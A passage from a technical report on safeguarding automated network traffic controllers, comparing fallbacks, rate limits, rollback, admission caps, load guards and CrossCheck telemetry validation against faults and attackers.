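Their program finds the worst permitted traffic matrix for each link, adjusts the splits to handle those matrices better, and repeats. On five real network layouts, the worst-case MLU was between 34% and 72% of the worst-case MLU under shortest-path routing. If the worst-case MLU is at most 1, no permitted traffic can overload a link. That includes an attacker's traffic, because a botnet cannot send more through an entry point than the connection there can carry.

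The two-path network shows how the three fallbacks differ. The table gives the true MLU when 12 Gbit/s enters, assuming the first path is shorter and the oblivious split is even.

| Fallback | Normal conditions | Second path really cut to 5 Gbit/s | Second path falsely reported as cut to 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Conventional optimiser | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.09 |
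| Oblivious routing | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Oblivious routing does not respond to the false report, but it also does not account for the real damage, because its guarantee assumes that the links have their full capacity. DOTE's evaluation showed that oblivious routing can also be inefficient on ordinary traffic.

An attacker may also trigger the fallback. If this network falls back to shortest paths, anyone who can set off a false alarm can overload it. The operator should therefore test the fallback under heavy traffic before relying on it.

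### Limits on change, caps and rollback

Limiting how fast the controller can shift traffic gives staff time to notice a problem. If it may move at most 1 Gbit/s between the two paths in each five-minute cycle, a faulty policy takes five cycles to go from 6 Gbit/s on each path to 11 on one and 1 on the other, and the first four cycles cause no loss.

The same limit slows the response to real damage. If the second path's capacity falls to 3 Gbit/s, an unrestricted controller can switch to 9-and-3 at the next cycle. The restricted one must first pass through 7-and-5 and 8-and-4, losing about 900 gigabits of traffic if senders do not slow down. The operator could exempt link failures from the limit, but then an attacker could get around the limit by faking a failure.

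In a staged rollout, a new model or program first controls only part of the network, but this does not always confine the damage. In the outage where the controller received a map missing a third of the network's capacity, the faulty update had reached only some of the regional programs that map the network. Another program then combined their maps into one global map, so the error reached the central controller. Like other tests, a staged rollout can also miss a backdoor.

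Rollback restores earlier routes or an earlier model, but only after somebody notices the fault. In CrossCheck's trial, it took people days to notice the doubled demand figures. Old routes may no longer suit the network, so they need the same checks as new ones. Restoring an older model does not help if that model was already poisoned.

Rolling back an admission controller does not cancel the contracts it has accepted, so a hard cap has to be applied before it accepts them. On the 10-unit link from the admission examples, a cap based on current use would allow both new 2-unit requests, even though demand could then reach 12 units. A cap based on contracts counts the 8 units that existing customers may use, so it allows only one of the requests. This leaves capacity idle when customers use less than they have reserved.

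Preventing wrongful refusals requires a rule that admits machines the model would refuse. In *Safeguard*, Lyu, Yu and Catudal (2026) added a fixed "allow" rule to an SDN that automatically blocks suspicious machines. The rule exempts any machine that has connected to a particular trusted service. In a small demonstration, which used deliberately strict hand-written tests in place of a learned classifier, the system blocked a legitimate machine only when the rule was absent.

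An admission controller could similarly accept any small request from a known customer if the request fits under the cap. The operator would then be less able to reserve capacity for more valuable requests, and an attacker who qualified for the exemption would also benefit.

### Guards that read false telemetry

The most serious objection to guards is that they may use the same false data as the controller. Suppose the two-path network reports 6 Gbit/s of demand when 12 Gbit/s is entering, and the policy sends everything down the first path. The load guard calculates an MLU of 0.6 and approves the route. The true MLU is 1.2, and the network loses 2 Gbit/s.

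A guard can turn a good route into a bad one. If the second path falsely reports a capacity of 1 Gbit/s and the policy still proposes a 6-and-6 split, the guard calculates an MLU of 6. No split is safe on the reported figures. If the guard then minimises the MLU, it installs a 10.9-and-1.1 split, which overloads the first path.

The guard therefore needs measurements that the same fault or attacker cannot alter. Signing the telemetry does not guarantee this, and operators' existing sanity checks are too weak. Krentsel and colleagues describe a check that raised an alarm only if a metropolitan region had lost all its routers, so it missed an error that removed many, but not all, of the routers. Stricter checks may reject accurate reports during a disaster.

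CrossCheck estimates a link's load from the counters at each end, the reported demand, and the loads on neighbouring links. The neighbouring links provide two estimates, because the traffic entering a router should equal the traffic leaving it. CrossCheck treats estimates within 5% of each other as agreeing and chooses the group with the most weight. It settles the most certain link first and uses the result to help settle the others. It then raises an alarm if the reported demand disagrees with the corrected loads on too many links.

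In simulations based on production traffic, it detected every case in which at least 5% of total demand was missing, and 74% of cases in which 2 to 3% was missing. It raised no false alarms even when 30% of the counters wrongly read zero. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day if the check ran every five minutes.

These tests used faults rather than attacks, and the check could miss a targeted falsification. On the production network, reported demand normally matched measured load to within 5.6% on about three quarters of links, and the alarm was raised if that share fell below 71.4%. In a network of 1,000 links, false demand data would typically have to cause mismatches on about 36 more links than usual to raise an alarm. An attacker who falsified the demand between one pair of sites, whose traffic crosses perhaps ten links, would probably go unnoticed.

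A compromised router can also falsify all its readings at once. In a simulation where faulty routers reported every working link as down, CrossCheck corrected about two thirds of the wrong link states even when more than a quarter of the routers were faulty. Coordinated false reports would be harder to correct, since two compromised routers that share a link can report matching false figures.

CrossCheck cannot detect genuine traffic that exploits a blind spot, but the load guard can correct the resulting split, so an operator needs both.

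### Which defence covers which failure

An intruder who takes over the controller may be able to switch off any check that runs on it. The guard should therefore run on a separate machine, and only that machine should have permission to install rules in the switches. Because that machine also becomes a target, its software should be simple enough to review. The core of CrossCheck is about 350 lines of code.

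A guard on a separate machine can also stop some misuse by an insider. Verification rejects a rule that discards a customer's packets if the requirements include that customer's ability to reach the exit and the insider cannot edit them. A small change in reward weights that only slows the customer's traffic would pass.

The table assumes the attacker cannot disable the defence. Most entries are inferred from how each defence works, because few of these defences have been tested against a deliberate attacker.

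| Defence | Overload from unusual traffic or a bad model | Overload from false telemetry | Loop, dead end or isolation breach | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-rule verification | No | No | Yes, if switches follow the recorded rules | No |
| Load guard | Yes, if it finds a safe split | No | No | No |
| Rules from past failures | Only failures similar to known ones | No | No | Possibly, but untested |
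| Independent input checks | No | Yes, for widespread errors | No | Only if false load figures caused it |
| Oblivious fallback | Yes, within the traffic limits | Yes, if its link capacities are correct | No | No |
| Limit on rate of change | Delays it | Delays it | No | No |
| Staged rollout and rollback | If the fault appears during the trial | Only if new software caused it | If the fault appears during the trial | If staff notice it |
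| Hard admission cap | Only if caused by accepting too much | Yes, for admissions, if based on contracts | No | No |
| Fixed "allow" rule | No | No | No | Yes, for requests that qualify |
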